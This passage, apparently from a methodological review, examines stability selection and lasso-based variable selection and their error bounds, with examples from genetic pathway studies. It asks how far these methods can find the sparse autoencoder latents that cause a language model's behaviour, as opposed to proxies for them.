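Suppose 1,000 latents are unrelated to the behaviour score and to one another, and a rule selects every latent whose correlation with the score is above 0.2 in size. On a fresh sample of 100 prompts, each latent has a 4.6% chance of being selected, so about 46 are. Now suppose the researcher has 200 prompts and repeatedly draws a random half of them. Over all 200, the latent most correlated with the score will typically have a correlation of about 0.24 by chance. In a random half, its correlation will still exceed 0.2 about 70% of the time. A latent unrelated to the score therefore tops the ranking, with a selection frequency of about 0.7.

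### The bound on false selections

Meinshausen and Bühlmann's answer is to set a threshold $\pi$ above one half and keep only the predictors whose selection frequency reaches it. Let $p$ be the number of candidates, $q$ the average number selected from each half-size subsample, and $V$ the number of false selections that pass the threshold. Under assumptions given below, they prove that

$$E(V) \le \frac{q^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,p}$$

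For an SAE with 16,384 latents, a regression that selects 50 per subsample and a threshold of 0.9, the bound is $2500 / (0.8 \times 16384) \approx 0.19$. If the assumptions hold, the researcher should expect at most about one false latent in every five such studies. For 185 pathways with five selected per subsample, the bound at the same threshold is $25 / (0.8 \times 185) \approx 0.17$. The bound grows with the square of the number selected per subsample, so selecting 20 pathways would raise it to 2.7.

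Shah and Samworth give a short proof that shows what each assumption is for. Split the data into two halves many times over, and run the selection on both halves each time. Suppose predictor $k$ has a selection frequency of 0.9. Then the procedure missed it in 10% of the halves, so at most 20% of the splits contain a miss, and in the other 80% both halves selected it. In general, a frequency of at least $\pi$ means that both halves selected $k$ in at least a share $2\pi - 1$ of the splits. If $p_k$ is the probability of selecting $k$ from a random half-size sample, both halves select it with probability $p_k^2$, because they are independent. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its average, then gives

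$$P(\text{frequency of } k \ge \pi) \le \frac{p_k^2}{2\pi - 1}$$

Summing this over the irrelevant predictors bounds the expected number of false selections. The individual $p_k$ are unknown, so Meinshausen and Bühlmann make two assumptions that let them use the known average $q/p$ instead. The first is that the procedure is no worse than random guessing, so it selects irrelevant predictors no more often than average. The second is that the irrelevant predictors are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels would not change the probability of any pattern of selections, so they all have the same $p_k$. The expected number of false selections is then at most $p \times (q/p)^2 / (2\pi - 1)$.

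Both assumptions hold in the example with 1,000 unrelated latents. At a threshold of 0.9, the bound is about 2.6, while the expected number of latents that pass is about 0.04.

### Whether latents or groups can be exchangeable

Suppose that none of the 16,384 latents matters and that the regression still selects 50 per subsample. If every latent is equally likely to be selected, $p_k$ is 0.003 and the bound of 0.19 is correct. If instead 100 latents are each selected half the time and the rest never, the average $q$ is still 50, so the formula still gives 0.19. But the sum of $p_k^2/0.8$ over all latents is now $100 \times 0.25 / 0.8 \approx 31$, so the proof no longer rules out dozens of false selections.

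Latents are more like the second case. Meinshausen and Bühlmann say the assumption holds if the irrelevant predictors are independent, or if they are jointly normal and every pair has the same correlation. *Stability Selection for Structured Variable Selection* (Philipp, Lee and Xing, 2017) points out that any small change to such a correlation pattern breaks the assumption, and gives linkage disequilibrium as an example from real data. Latents depart from the pattern further, since some fire on half of all prompts and others on a handful. A latent that is silent throughout a subsample cannot enter the regression. A latent that tracks the topic of the prompt is much more likely to be selected than one that responds to punctuation, even if the model uses neither.

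When predictors are grouped, the assumption also depends on how the analyst draws the groups. Philipp and colleagues say it would hold if the predictors were exchangeable and the groups were disjoint, equal in size and covered every predictor, with each group either wholly relevant or wholly irrelevant. If the groups differed in size, it would also require square-root weights and independent predictors. The pathways in the genetic studies have none of these properties.

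Silver and Montana's calibrated weights only partly fix this. They equalise the pathways' chances of entering first, but the assumption has to hold for the whole selected set. Silver and colleagues note that when the regression selects several pathways at once, overlapping pathways will have unequal selection frequencies under pure noise, even without any bias. The assumption also has to hold when some pathways do affect the trait, and then an irrelevant pathway that shares genes with a causal one is more likely to be selected than other irrelevant pathways.

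Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that the assumption is stronger than one would like, but report that the bound held very well on real data. A likely reason is that the bound is loose. In the example with 1,000 latents, the true error rate could have been sixty times higher without exceeding it.

### Complementary pairs

Shah and Samworth remove the exchangeability assumption by changing what the bound counts. Their procedure draws subsamples in complementary pairs, which means that every random half comes with the other half of the data. They then define $L_\theta$ as the set of predictors whose selection probability $p_k$ is at most $\theta$, and prove that

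$$E\,|\hat S_\pi \cap L_\theta| \le \frac{\theta}{2\pi - 1}\, E\,|\hat S_{n/2} \cap L_\theta|$$

where $\hat S_\pi$ is the set of predictors that pass the threshold and $\hat S_{n/2}$ is the set that one run selects from half the data. They suggest $\theta = q/p$, so that an error means keeping a predictor with a below-average selection probability. With 1,000 predictors, 50 selected per run and a threshold of 0.6, the procedure keeps on average at most a quarter as many of these as a single run selects.

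This theorem makes no assumption about the quality of the selection procedure or the correlations among predictors, and it holds even with a single pair of halves. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's proof averages over every possible half of the data, which is already 6,435 subsets for 15 observations. The theorem also allows tuning $\lambda$ separately in each half. *2D Stability Selection* (2026), which extends the theorem, states the condition that selection from one half may use only the data in that half. Clustering latents into groups using all the prompts, and then subsampling the same prompts, breaks this condition. Clustering on a separate set of prompts avoids the problem.

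Since $|\hat S_{n/2} \cap L_\theta|$ is unknown, users replace its average with $q$, which again gives a bound of 0.19 for 16,384 latents. Shah and Samworth's tighter version gives about 0.07 with 50 pairs if, for each low-probability predictor, the number of pairs in which both halves select it has a single-peaked distribution, as their simulations suggest.

*Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) states that the new bound, in exchange for its generality, no longer limits the number of irrelevant predictors selected. For example, the 100 latents with a selection probability of 0.5 are all far above the average of 0.003, so none counts as an error. The bound of 0.19 holds, but every latent on the researcher's list may still be irrelevant.

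### What counts as a false selection

In Meinshausen and Bühlmann's theorem, a selection is false if the predictor has a coefficient of zero in the true linear model. In Shah and Samworth's, it is false if the procedure would rarely select the same predictor from half the data. A researcher looking for causes needs a third definition, under which a selection is false if setting the latent's activation leaves the behaviour score unchanged. A selection that is false under any one of these definitions can be correct under another.

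| Latent | False by its coefficient? | False by its selection probability? | Does setting it change the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy for a cause in an unrecorded layer | no | no, if selected often | no |
| Proxy that often displaces its recorded cause | yes | no | no |
| Early latent that acts only through a later, recorded latent | yes | yes, if the later one keeps it out | yes |

The last row follows from how regression treats indirect causes. If latent A drives latent B, and B drives the score, then a regression that includes both gives A a coefficient of zero, because A adds no information about the score once B is known. Ablating A would still change the score. A regression on latents from several layers at once could discard many causes this way.

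The extension in *2D Stability Selection* covers any fixed set of predictors, so it also gives a bound under the causal definition. Among latents with no effect on the score, the expected number that pass the threshold is at most the sum of their $p_k^2$, divided by $2\pi - 1$. This bound doesn't help much. A proxy with a selection probability of 0.9 contributes $0.81 / 0.8$, slightly more than one false selection, so the bound would hold even if every such proxy passed. The researcher also can't compute the sum without knowing which latents have no effect, which is what the study was meant to find out.

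Some methods combine resampling with causal claims, but those claims depend on a separate step that estimates causal effects. *Estimating causal effects of time-dependent exposures on a binary endpoint* describes Causal Stability Ranking, which uses a separate algorithm to estimate each variable's causal effect on 100 subsamples, then ranks the variables by how often their estimated effect is among the $q$ largest. *Causal Stability Selection* (2026) likewise uses estimated treatment effects in the selection step, and its recovery guarantee includes an extra term for the error in those estimates. If the estimates are biased in the same way in every subsample, the wrong variables will be stable.

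*SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026), a tool for analysing DNA sequences, uses stability as one of several checks. It measures how often each sequence feature is selected across 100 half-samples, and separately tests the feature's association with the outcome and the loss of accuracy when the feature is removed from the model. The removal test measures the feature's effect on the predictive model, not its effect on the biology. Similarly, removing a feature from a regression on latents is different from ablating the latent itself.

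### Ranking without a threshold

Both pathway papers rank by selection frequency and set no threshold, so neither has an error bound. The theorems limit how many false selections reach a frequency fixed in advance, so they don't apply to the top ten of a list. Something ranks first even in pure noise, as the latent with a frequency of 0.7 did. The formula's denominator, $2\pi - 1$, is zero at a threshold of one half and negative below it, so the formula gives no bound for a pathway that ranks third with a frequency of 0.4.

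A high selection frequency means that the regression would probably select the variable again from similar data, whether or not the variable is a cause. Silver and colleagues call selection frequencies a direct measure of confidence in the selected variables, but this is true only of confidence that the selection is stable.

A ranking can still be preferable, because thresholds chosen from the bound are often very strict. Melikechi and Miller (2024), in *Integrated path stability selection*, simulated 200 observations of 1,000 independent predictors, 20 of which mattered. Stability selection usually made no false selections but found few of the 20. The lasso with cross-validation found about 14 but also made more than 50 false selections. A geneticist with the budget to follow up ten pathways may reasonably prefer the ten best candidates to a single candidate covered by the error bound.

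Melikechi and Miller also provide a method that gives both a ranking and an error bound. They combine a predictor's selection frequencies over a range of $\lambda$ into one number, and prove a much tighter bound on the expected number of false selections when predictors are selected by that number. Each predictor's score is the smallest bound at which the method would select it, so ranking by score gives every position in the list an error estimate. In an example with 15 relevant predictors out of 200 and a target of one expected false selection, the original method found two of the 15, while one version of the new method found eight and made one false selection. The predictors in this example were again independent, and a false selection still meant selecting a predictor whose coefficient was zero.

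### Evidence for group penalties

*A Selective Review of Group Selection in High-Dimensional Models* (2012) described stability selection as applicable to group penalties but left comparison with other methods to future work. Groups can be used in two ways. One is to run the ordinary lasso and use the groups only when counting selections. *Cluster Stability Selection* (Faletto and Bien, 2022) records how often the lasso selects at least one member of a cluster, and shows that versions of both error guarantees hold for clusters. Counting by cluster prevents selections from being divided among near-duplicates that replace one another from sample to sample, but it favours big clusters. If each of 16,384 irrelevant latents is selected independently with probability 0.003, a cluster of 100 has a 26% chance of containing at least one selected latent.

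The pathway studies instead put the groups into the penalty. Philipp and colleagues tested this on thousands of simulated responses, using both artificial and genetic predictors. For the group lasso, they made the groups as simple as possible, with four predictors each, no overlaps, and every group either wholly relevant or wholly irrelevant. They also tested the structured input-output lasso, which handles overlapping groups and several responses at once. For both methods, they set the threshold so that the bound on false selections was 1. The average numbers of false selections were as follows.

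| Method | Independent predictors | Ten hidden factors | Simulated human genome | All designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.00 | 0.51 | 1.04 | 0.20 |
| Group lasso | 0.00 | 4.21 | 1.31 | 1.27 |
| Structured input-output lasso | 0.00 | 9.28 | 12.95 | 4.95 |

These counts are of single predictors, so 1.27 is about a third of a group of four. Counting groups instead would divide the bound by four, and the group lasso would still exceed it.

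The design with ten hidden factors is probably the closest to a language model. Each predictor mixes ten shared influences with its own noise, much as latents respond to the topic, language and style of a prompt. In this design, the group lasso made about four times as many false selections as the bound allows, even when its groups exactly matched the true ones. With overlapping groups, the number of false selections often jumped from zero to 10 or 15 as Philipp and colleagues lowered the threshold, and doubling the weight of the group penalty raised the average number.

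The rankings did better than the error bounds. Philipp and colleagues compared how many relevant predictors each method found before its first false one. Adding stability selection improved this number in 42 of 56 settings for the group lasso and in 21 of 26 for the structured input-output lasso. To control errors when the groups are complicated, they recommend screen and clean, which uses the groups to pick candidates from one half of the data, then ignores the groups and tests the candidates by ordinary regression on the other half. On the simulated genome with overlapping groups, screen and clean averaged 0.87 false selections, compared with 12.95 for stability selection.

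## What correlation does to selection and to its guarantees

In Philipp and colleagues' simulations, correlation among predictors made the group methods exceed their error bound. Correlation causes two separate problems for the lasso. It may select a predictor that has no effect, and may keep doing so however much data there is. It may also switch between similar predictors from one subsample to the next, so that none of them reaches a high selection frequency, although more data eventually stops this switching.

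### An error that more data does not remove

Suppose latents 1 and 2 are uncorrelated and each affects a behaviour score with a coefficient of 0.5. Latent 3 has no effect on the score but correlates at 0.6 with each of them, as a broad latent for place names might correlate with narrower ones for cities and for countries. The covariance with the score is 0.5 for latents 1 and 2, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6 for latent 3. Latent 3 therefore has the strongest association with the score, even without sampling noise.

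The lasso cannot keep only latents 1 and 2. If it did, the penalty would shrink each of their coefficients from 0.5 to 0.5 − λ, leaving each with a covariance of λ with the unexplained part of the score. Latent 3 has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them, so its covariance with the unexplained part would be 1.2λ. The lasso selects any latent whose covariance with the unexplained part exceeds λ, so it would also select latent 3. Lowering λ doesn't help, because 1.2λ still exceeds λ.

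The lasso selects only latent 3 for any λ between 0.35 and 0.6. At λ = 0.1 it selects all three latents, with coefficients of about 0.36, 0.36 and 0.07. If a researcher fixed λ at 0.4 and had plenty of prompts, latent 3 would have a selection frequency of 1 and the two causal latents would each have a frequency of 0.

Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, worked out when this happens. Let $S$ be the predictors with nonzero true coefficients and $N$ the rest. The irrepresentable condition is

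$$\left|C_{NS}\,C_{SS}^{-1}\,\mathrm{sign}(\beta_S)\right| < 1$$

for every predictor in $N$. Here $C_{SS}$ holds the correlations among the predictors in $S$, $C_{NS}$ holds their correlations with the predictors in $N$, and $\mathrm{sign}(\beta_S)$ is a column of plus and minus ones. In the example the left side is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. For a fixed set of predictors, Zhao and Yu prove that if the condition holds, the lasso finds exactly the right predictors with a probability that approaches one as the data grow. If the left side stays at or above 1, no choice of λ achieves this.

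Selection depends on the signs of the causes' effects as well as on the correlations. If latent 2 lowered the score instead of raising it, the left side would be 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 and latent 3 would stay out. Zhao and Yu show this with 1,000 observations and an inert predictor made of two thirds of each cause plus noise. The inert predictor entered first and stayed in the model when the causes had coefficients of 2 and 3, but a suitable λ excluded it when they changed the 2 to −2.

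With a single cause, the limit always holds unless a proxy correlates with the cause perfectly. This is why the lasso correctly dropped latent 2 in the first section's example, despite its correlation of 0.9 with the cause. The limit is easier to break when there are more causes. With nine uncorrelated causes that all push the score the same way, an inert latent breaks it with a correlation of only 0.12 with each (9 × 0.12 = 1.08). Any λ low enough to keep all nine causes would then keep the inert latent too. A latent that tracks the general topic of the prompt could easily be correlated this strongly with many narrower latents.

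Zhao and Yu tested how often the condition holds by drawing 1,000 random correlation matrices for each of many problem sizes. With 256 predictors, it held in 19.5% of the matrices if 32 predictors had an effect, and in none if 64 did. In another simulation, with five causes among 32 predictors, 67 of 100 random designs violated the condition. When a design violated it by a wide margin, the lasso had little chance of finding the right set at any λ. Latents probably satisfy the condition more often than random matrices do if most pairs are nearly uncorrelated. But if only the number of causes and the size of the correlations are known, guaranteeing the condition with ten causes requires every correlation to be below 1/19, or about 0.05.

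Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed a remedy, the randomised lasso, which multiplies each predictor's penalty by a random factor. In the three-latent example, if λ is 0.02 and each factor is 1 or 5 with equal probability, both causes are selected in every draw. Latent 3 is selected when its own factor is 1 or when all three factors are 5, a total of 62.5% of draws, so a threshold of 0.9 would keep exactly the two causes. Their consistency proof needs a weaker condition than the irrepresentable one, but it too describes what happens as the data grow. In *A Stable Lasso*, Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2025) found that drawing new random penalties for each subsample performed poorly in simulations with small samples and strong correlations.

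### The same condition for groups

Bach (2007), in *Consistency of the Group Lasso and Multiple Kernel Learning*, extended the condition to groups. Let $J$ be the groups that matter. Every other group $i$ must satisfy

$$\frac{1}{w_i}\left\|\Sigma_{iJ}\,\Sigma_{JJ}^{-1}\,u_J\right\|_2 < 1, \qquad u_j = w_j\,\frac{\beta_j}{\|\beta_j\|_2}$$

where $\Sigma$ holds the covariances, $w$ the group weights and $\beta_j$ the true coefficients of group $j$. The vector $u_j$ replaces the sign. It gives the direction of the group's effect, scaled by the group's weight.

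Whether an inert group is selected therefore depends on how strongly it correlates with the particular combination of members through which each causal group acts. Suppose two causal groups and an inert one each have four latents and a weight of 1. Latents within a group are uncorrelated, as are the two causal groups, and each inert latent correlates at 0.6 with its counterpart in both causal groups. If both causal groups act through their first latent, the left side is again 1.2 and the inert group is selected. If one acts through its first latent and the other through its second, the left side is about 0.85 and the inert group is not selected.

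The weights create a failure that the plain lasso doesn't have. In the earlier example, the cause and its proxy correlate with the score at 0.80 and 0.72 and with each other at 0.9. Suppose the cause is in a group of 25 latents, the proxy is in a group of four, and all the other latents are irrelevant and uncorrelated with everything. The square-root weights are then 5 and 2, so the left side is 5 × 0.9 / 2 = 2.25. The penalty shrinks the cause's coefficient more because its group is larger, and the proxy's less penalized group accounts for some of the effect that this shrinkage leaves unexplained. With unlimited data, the group lasso selects only the proxy's group for any λ between about 0.05 and 0.36. Weights calibrated on shuffled scores would not prevent this, since they protect only against selection by chance.

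Bach proves that a group lasso with a suitably shrinking λ finds the right groups if the left side is below 1 for every inert group. If it is above 1 for any of them, no λ, even one chosen after seeing the data, gives both the right groups and the right coefficients. A λ that does not shrink can sometimes give the right groups with the wrong coefficients. The theorem assumes a fixed set of known groups and an invertible covariance matrix. It does not cover Silver and Montana's regression, because their overlapping group lasso duplicates columns, which makes the matrix non-invertible.

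Bach points out that, with enough data, one can simply fit an ordinary regression and drop every group with small coefficients. This finds the right groups at any level of correlation short of perfect dependence. It requires more observations than predictors, which rules it out for a genetic study of 253 people, but a researcher who has already cut 100,000 latents to a few hundred could do it with a few thousand prompts. A nonzero coefficient would still not show that a latent causes the model's behaviour.

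### Vote splitting

Suppose ten latents carry nearly the same signal, and the lasso selects one of them in each subsample. If it selects each equally often, each has a selection frequency of 0.1, so a threshold of 0.9 rejects all ten, a problem called vote splitting. Statisticians had long noticed that the lasso tends to pick one predictor from a correlated cluster, but Faletto and Bien say they were the first to prove it.

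Their theorem concerns a score

$$y = \beta_Z Z + X_3 + \varepsilon$$

where $Z$ is a hidden cause and $\beta_Z$ is slightly above 1, so that $Z$ matters a little more than $X_3$. The analyst records $X_3$ and two proxies, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each equal to $Z$ plus a little independent noise. As λ decreases, one of the proxies enters first. It explains most of what the other could have explained, so $X_3$ enters next. By symmetry, each proxy is equally likely to be the one that enters. If every subsample selects the first two predictors to enter, the selection frequencies tend to 1/2 for each proxy and 1 for $X_3$, even though either proxy predicts the score better than $X_3$ does.

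The theorem covers only a narrow setting, in which the noise in the proxies shrinks at a particular rate as the sample grows and $\beta_Z$ lies in an interval that closes in on 1. Its error term shrinks slowly, as $(\log n)^{3/2}/n^{1/4}$, so the theorem guarantees little at any realistic sample size.

In a simulation, Faletto and Bien generated 200 observations of 100 features. Ten were proxies that correlated at 0.9 with a hidden cause of the score, whose coefficient was 1.5. Another ten affected the score directly but more weakly, with coefficients from 1 down to about 0.32, and the other 80 were noise. Many of the weak features had higher selection frequencies than the proxies. Over 1,000 repetitions, stability selection was the most stable method at most model sizes because it tended not to select the proxies, but it predicted new data worse than the plain lasso at most sizes.

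This ranking is wrong for prediction but right for finding causes, because the weak features have effects of their own and the proxies don't. Vote splitting harms a search for causes when the cause itself is recorded but some resamples select a near-duplicate instead.

Telling a cause from its proxy takes more prompts when the two are more correlated or when the cause is less correlated with the score. Suppose a cause correlates with the score at 0.8. For it to correlate more strongly with the score than its proxy does in 95% of samples, each sample needs about 40 prompts if the cause and proxy correlate at 0.9, about 300 at 0.99 and about 3,000 at 0.999, by a normal approximation. Half of Guo and colleagues' 7,063 prompts would be enough in all three cases. But if the cause correlates with the score at only 0.08, separating it from a proxy that correlates with it at 0.99 takes about 85,000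 prompts. In language models, vote splitting should therefore mainly affect behaviours that depend a little on many latents.

### Counting clusters instead of members

Faletto and Bien address this problem with cluster stability selection, described earlier, which counts a cluster as selected if the lasso selects any of its members. In the theorem's setting, the cluster {1, 2} has an expected selection frequency at least as high as $X_3$'s once the sample is large enough. In the simulation, where they gave the method the correct clusters, it predicted better than both the lasso and ordinary stability selection.

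They offer three ways to turn a selected cluster into a predictor: averaging its members equally, weighting them by how often each was selected, or keeping only the most frequently selected member. Equal averaging predicted best when all the members were equally good proxies for the hidden cause, because their separate noise partly cancels. Frequency weighting did better when five proxies had a correlation of 0.9 with the cause and ten had a correlation of 0.5. They also tested the methods on 1,058 lines of thale cress, using 1,000 SNPs to predict flowering time and estimating the clusters from the correlations. Frequency weighting again predicted best.

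None of these tests identifies which member of a cluster is the cause. When a cluster contains a cause and its proxy, each member's selection frequency measures how often it had the stronger association in a subsample. A researcher can therefore use a cluster's frequency to find a small set of latents worth testing, but has to intervene on those latents to test whether they are causes.

### Votes split between groups

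Counting by cluster works only if the interchangeable latents are in the same cluster. Suppose five near-duplicate latents are in five different groups of equal size, and a sixth group contains a weaker, unrelated cause. If the regression selects two groups per subsample, it will typically select one of the five and then the sixth. Each of the five groups then has a selection frequency of about 0.2, and the sixth has a frequency of about 1. If the five latents were in one group, that group would also have a frequency of about 1. The ranking thus depends on how the researcher drew the groups.

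Selections are rarely split this evenly between real groups. If the groups differ in size or weight, the one with the lowest penalty may be selected in every subsample, as the group of four was above. Selection is then perfectly stable, but the selected group may be a proxy. Overlapping groups also create ties between copies of the same latent, and adding more prompts cannot break those ties.

Separate fitting prevents this vote splitting because the regression can select all five groups every time. However, groups of pure proxies then also get high selection frequencies.

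A researcher who prefers joint fitting could combine groups that replace one another into a larger set, and count the set as selected if any of its groups is. The set of five groups would then have a selection frequency of about 1. Faletto and Bien's guarantee would carry over if every group belonged to exactly one set and the researcher formed the sets on separate data. The researcher could conclude only that at least one of the five groups carries a signal related to the score. In a language model, testing the five would then take only six ablations, one for each group and one of all five together in case they compensate for one another.

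### Measuring stability by what the selected set can reproduce

Hard clusters describe correlation crudely, because a latent may be partly redundant with several others without nearly duplicating any of them. The stability index in *Robust Selection Stability Estimation in Correlated Spaces* (Hamer and Dupont, 2021) deals with this by matching variables that contribute the same information to different predictive models. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (Zhang, Bien and Taeb, 2025) builds a selection method on this idea.

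Subspace stability measures how well the features selected in a subsample can reproduce a given feature, whether or not it was among them. For a single feature, it is the share of that feature's variance that a linear combination of the selected features explains, averaged over subsamples. Suppose the regression selects only latent 1 in half the subsamples and only latent 2 in the other half, and the two correlate at 0.9. Each has a selection frequency of 0.5, but each explains 0.9² = 0.81 of the other's variance, so both have a subspace stability of (1 + 0.81)/2 = 0.905.

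For a set of features, the measure is the lowest stability of any linear combination of its members. The set {1, 2} scores only 0.05, because no subsample captures the difference between the two latents well. At a threshold of 0.8, the method would therefore return two alternative models, one with latent 1 and one with latent 2, but never a model with both. The search algorithm builds each model by adding one feature at a time until every further addition would lower the set's score below the threshold.

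One synthetic test used a threshold of 0.8 and, as the base procedure, a regression that limits the number of nonzero coefficients directly instead of penalising their size. Ordinary stability selection chose no features and had a prediction error of 17.38, cluster stability selection chose eight and had an error of 9.20, and the subspace method chose 12 and had an error of 0.32. In a second test, with the lasso as the base procedure, all three methods had an error of 0.19. By Zhang and colleagues' measure of false positives, the three averaged between 0.90 and 1.07, compared with 4.52 for the lasso alone. The subspace method's advantage over older methods therefore depends a lot on the data and the base procedure.

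That measure of false positives also means the results can't be read causally, because it gives partial credit for correlation. If the only true feature is missed and a proxy correlated with it at 0.9 is selected instead, the proxy counts as 0.81 of a true positive and 0.19 of a false positive. Zhang and colleagues argue that when features are nearly identical, aiming for the exact true set is not meaningful without a very large sample or a very strong signal. They aim for any model with one feature from each relevant cluster. This is reasonable for prediction, but ablating one feature might change the behaviour completely, while ablating its proxy might not change it at all.

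The list of alternatives is nonetheless useful. On gene activity from 189 breast tumours, the method returned many models of similar stability, including sets of three genes that differed in only one gene, where the two interchangeable genes had a correlation of 0.926. A single ranked list would have hidden this choice. For latents, the alternatives would show which ones a researcher cannot distinguish using the recorded data, and so which ones to ablate.

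### Removing the correlation, or deciding in advance who wins

In *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation*, Nouraie, Smith and Muller (2025) make the predictors uncorrelated before applying the lasso. They first rank the predictors by how useful they seem for predicting the response, using a method that takes correlation into account. Then they go down the list and replace each predictor with the part of it that the earlier ones cannot explain, rescaled to a standard size. They run stability selection on these new predictors.

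In the example with two causes (latents 1 and 2) and an inert latent (latent 3), this works if the causes come first. Subtracting 0.6 of each cause from latent 3 leaves a remainder unrelated to the score, so the lasso excludes it. If latent 3 comes first, it keeps its full covariance of 0.6 with the score, and the rescaled remainders of latents 1 and 2 have covariances of about 0.17 and 0.33. At λ = 0.4, the lasso then selects only the inert latent.

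Nouraie and colleagues prove that the new data satisfy the irrepresentable condition if no predictor is an exact combination of the others and every relevant predictor precedes the irrelevant ones it correlates with. The second requirement assumes much of what the selection was supposed to find out. Their simulations had 50 observations of 500 predictors in five correlated blocks, with one relevant predictor per block. With ranking, decorrelation improved both stability and accuracy, which they scored by combining the share of selections that are correct with the share of relevant predictors found. When they skipped the ranking and put the relevant predictor last in each block, stability still improved, but accuracy was zero at every threshold.

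The Stable Lasso uses the same kind of ranking but leaves the predictors as they are. It multiplies the penalty on the predictor ranked $r$ by

$$w_r = 1 - \frac{1}{r}$$

so the top predictor has no penalty, the next has half the usual penalty, and predictors far down the list have almost the full amount. When two predictors are near-duplicates, the higher-ranked one is cheaper and tends to win in every subsample.

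Nouraie and colleagues compute the ranking once, on all the data, and use the same weights in every subsample, so some of the added stability comes from reusing the weights. They note that any fixed set of unequal weights should make the lasso's selections more stable, even weights chosen for bad reasons. The complementary-pairs error bound does not apply, because the weights are computed from both halves of the data.

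Their simulations at least measured accuracy separately from stability. With 100 observations of 1,000 predictors, and correlations between 0.8 and 0.99 within blocks, the Stable Lasso was the most accurate of the lasso variants in the main comparison at every threshold, and its median stability was 0.75. An adaptive lasso, which took its weights from a first lasso fit, was more stable than the Stable Lasso but less accurate than the ordinary lasso, presumably because it repeated the first fit's mistakes in every subsample.

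This check is seldom possible with real data. In a study of 60 mice with activity measured for 22,575 genes, the Stable Lasso raised the highest stability score from 0.054 to 0.85. It selected two genes, with frequencies of 1 and 0.88. Earlier analyses of the same data had also reported both genes, which mildly supports the selection. But the Stable Lasso puts no penalty on the gene ranked first, so the regression would select that gene in practically every subsample even if the ranking were wrong.

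Decorrelation and the Stable Lasso can both help find a cause if the initial ranking puts it ahead of its proxies. If the ranking puts a proxy ahead of the cause, they make the method select that proxy more consistently.

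## What the procedure found in genetics

Silver and Montana knew that correlation can make the group lasso select the wrong groups. To test how much this matters in practice, they simulated traits with known causes from real genotypes and checked how high the procedure ranked the causal pathways. They used the chromosome 1 genotypes described earlier, from 743 people, with 551 overlapping pathways. Real genotypes preserve LD and the overlaps between pathways, which simulations with independent SNPs leave out.

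### Invented traits on real genotypes

In each run, they picked three or ten SNPs from a randomly chosen pathway and built a trait from those SNPs plus noise. They counted a pathway as causal only if it contained all the chosen SNPs. This is stricter than the definition in their model, where one causal SNP is enough, but most runs still had several causal pathways because many genes belong to more than one pathway.

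The main measure was the share of runs in which at least one causal pathway ranked in the top 28 of the 551 pathways, a cutoff that corresponds to a false positive rate of 5%. With ten causal SNPs and the larger of two effect sizes, the calibrated weights raised this share from 29% to 62%. With the standard square-root weights, 55% of runs had no causal pathway in the top 100, compared with 18% after calibration.

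They then compared the calibrated procedure with GenGen, a widely used method that tests SNPs one at a time. GenGen scores each gene by its most strongly associated SNP and checks whether a pathway's genes rank higher than other genes. The table shows the share of the 500 runs per scenario in which a causal pathway ranked in the top 28.

| Causal SNPs | Where they lie | Trait variance explained by each | Group lasso | GenGen |
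|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | anywhere in the pathway | 0.1% | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| 3 | anywhere in the pathway | 0.1% | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| 3 | in one gene | 0.1% | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| 10 | anywhere in the pathway | 0.004% | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 3 | anywhere in the pathway | 0.004% | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| 3 | in one gene | 0.004% | 0.79 | 0.45 |

The group lasso did better in all six scenarios. (One sentence in the paper names GenGen as the more powerful method, but this is a slip, since the paper's own table and discussion show the opposite.)

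However, the results for small effects are suspiciously good. With three causal SNPs, making each effect 25 times smaller only reduced the group lasso's success from 0.61 to 0.59 in one comparison and from 0.81 to 0.79 in another. Among 743 people, a SNP with no effect explains about 0.13% of the variance by chance, over 30 times as much as each causal SNP explained in the scenarios with the smaller effects. The data can therefore have contained very little information about which pathways were causal.

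A likelier explanation is that many runs had a lot of causal pathways. A random ranking would place at least one of ten causal pathways in the top 28 about 41% of the time, and at least one of twenty about 65%. Silver and Montana also use the number of causal pathways to explain why success rose when there were fewer causal SNPs. They don't report any runs with the effects set to zero, which would have shown how much of each figure was due to chance.

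GenGen scored lower even though there were just as many causal pathways to find. But GenGen computes every pathway's score from the same gene scores, so overlapping pathways probably rank high or low together, making it less likely that at least one ranks near the top by chance. The clearest evidence of a real signal comes from the scenarios with ten causal SNPs, where success fell from 0.62 to 0.44 when the effects were smaller.

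Neither method often ranked the causal pathways at the very top. Silver and Montana also used a score that equals 1 when the causal pathways fill the first places. The group lasso scored below 3 in 13% of runs in the easiest scenario and in 1 to 3% of runs in the others. GenGen did at least as well on this measure in four of the six scenarios. The procedure would help a researcher who can follow up 28 candidates much more than one who can follow up only the first.

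### Genes ranked better than SNPs

In their 2013 paper, Silver and colleagues switched to the sparse group lasso to find SNPs and genes as well as pathways. In their first simulation, pathway information helped when the causal SNPs shared a pathway and hurt when they were scattered. Their third simulation again used real genotypes, now from 1,040 people, with 75,389 SNPs in 4,734 genes and 185 pathways. They drew five or 50 causal SNPs from one pathway and ran each of six scenarios 400 times, tuning the regression to select a single pathway in each subsample.

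They deleted the causal SNPs from the data before fitting. This is realistic, because genotyping arrays measure only some of the positions where people differ, but it meant the regression could select only proxies. They counted a selected SNP as correct if it correlated strongly enough with a deleted causal SNP, and a gene as correct if a causal SNP mapped to it.

Ranking single SNPs by selection frequency worked poorly, even when a selected SNP's close correlates also counted as selected. With five weak causes, the regression selected an average of 85 SNPs per subsample, but about 4,900 different SNPs across all subsamples in a run. Ranking genes worked much better. Correlated SNPs near the same gene replace one another from subsample to subsample, but each counts as a selection of that gene.

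The pathway method's gene ranking also beat a standard test of one SNP at a time, especially when many small effects were spread over a pathway. Both methods did well when five SNPs together explained 20% of the trait's variance, but when 50 SNPs explained the same 20%, the standard test did poorly and the pathway method still ranked the causal genes high.

So the procedure could find the right gene when the causal SNP itself was missing, because LD is mostly local. A proxy usually lies close to the causal SNP and often maps to the same gene. This may not hold in language models, where two latents that fire on the same prompts need not be related in any other way, and a proxy may give no indication of where the cause is.

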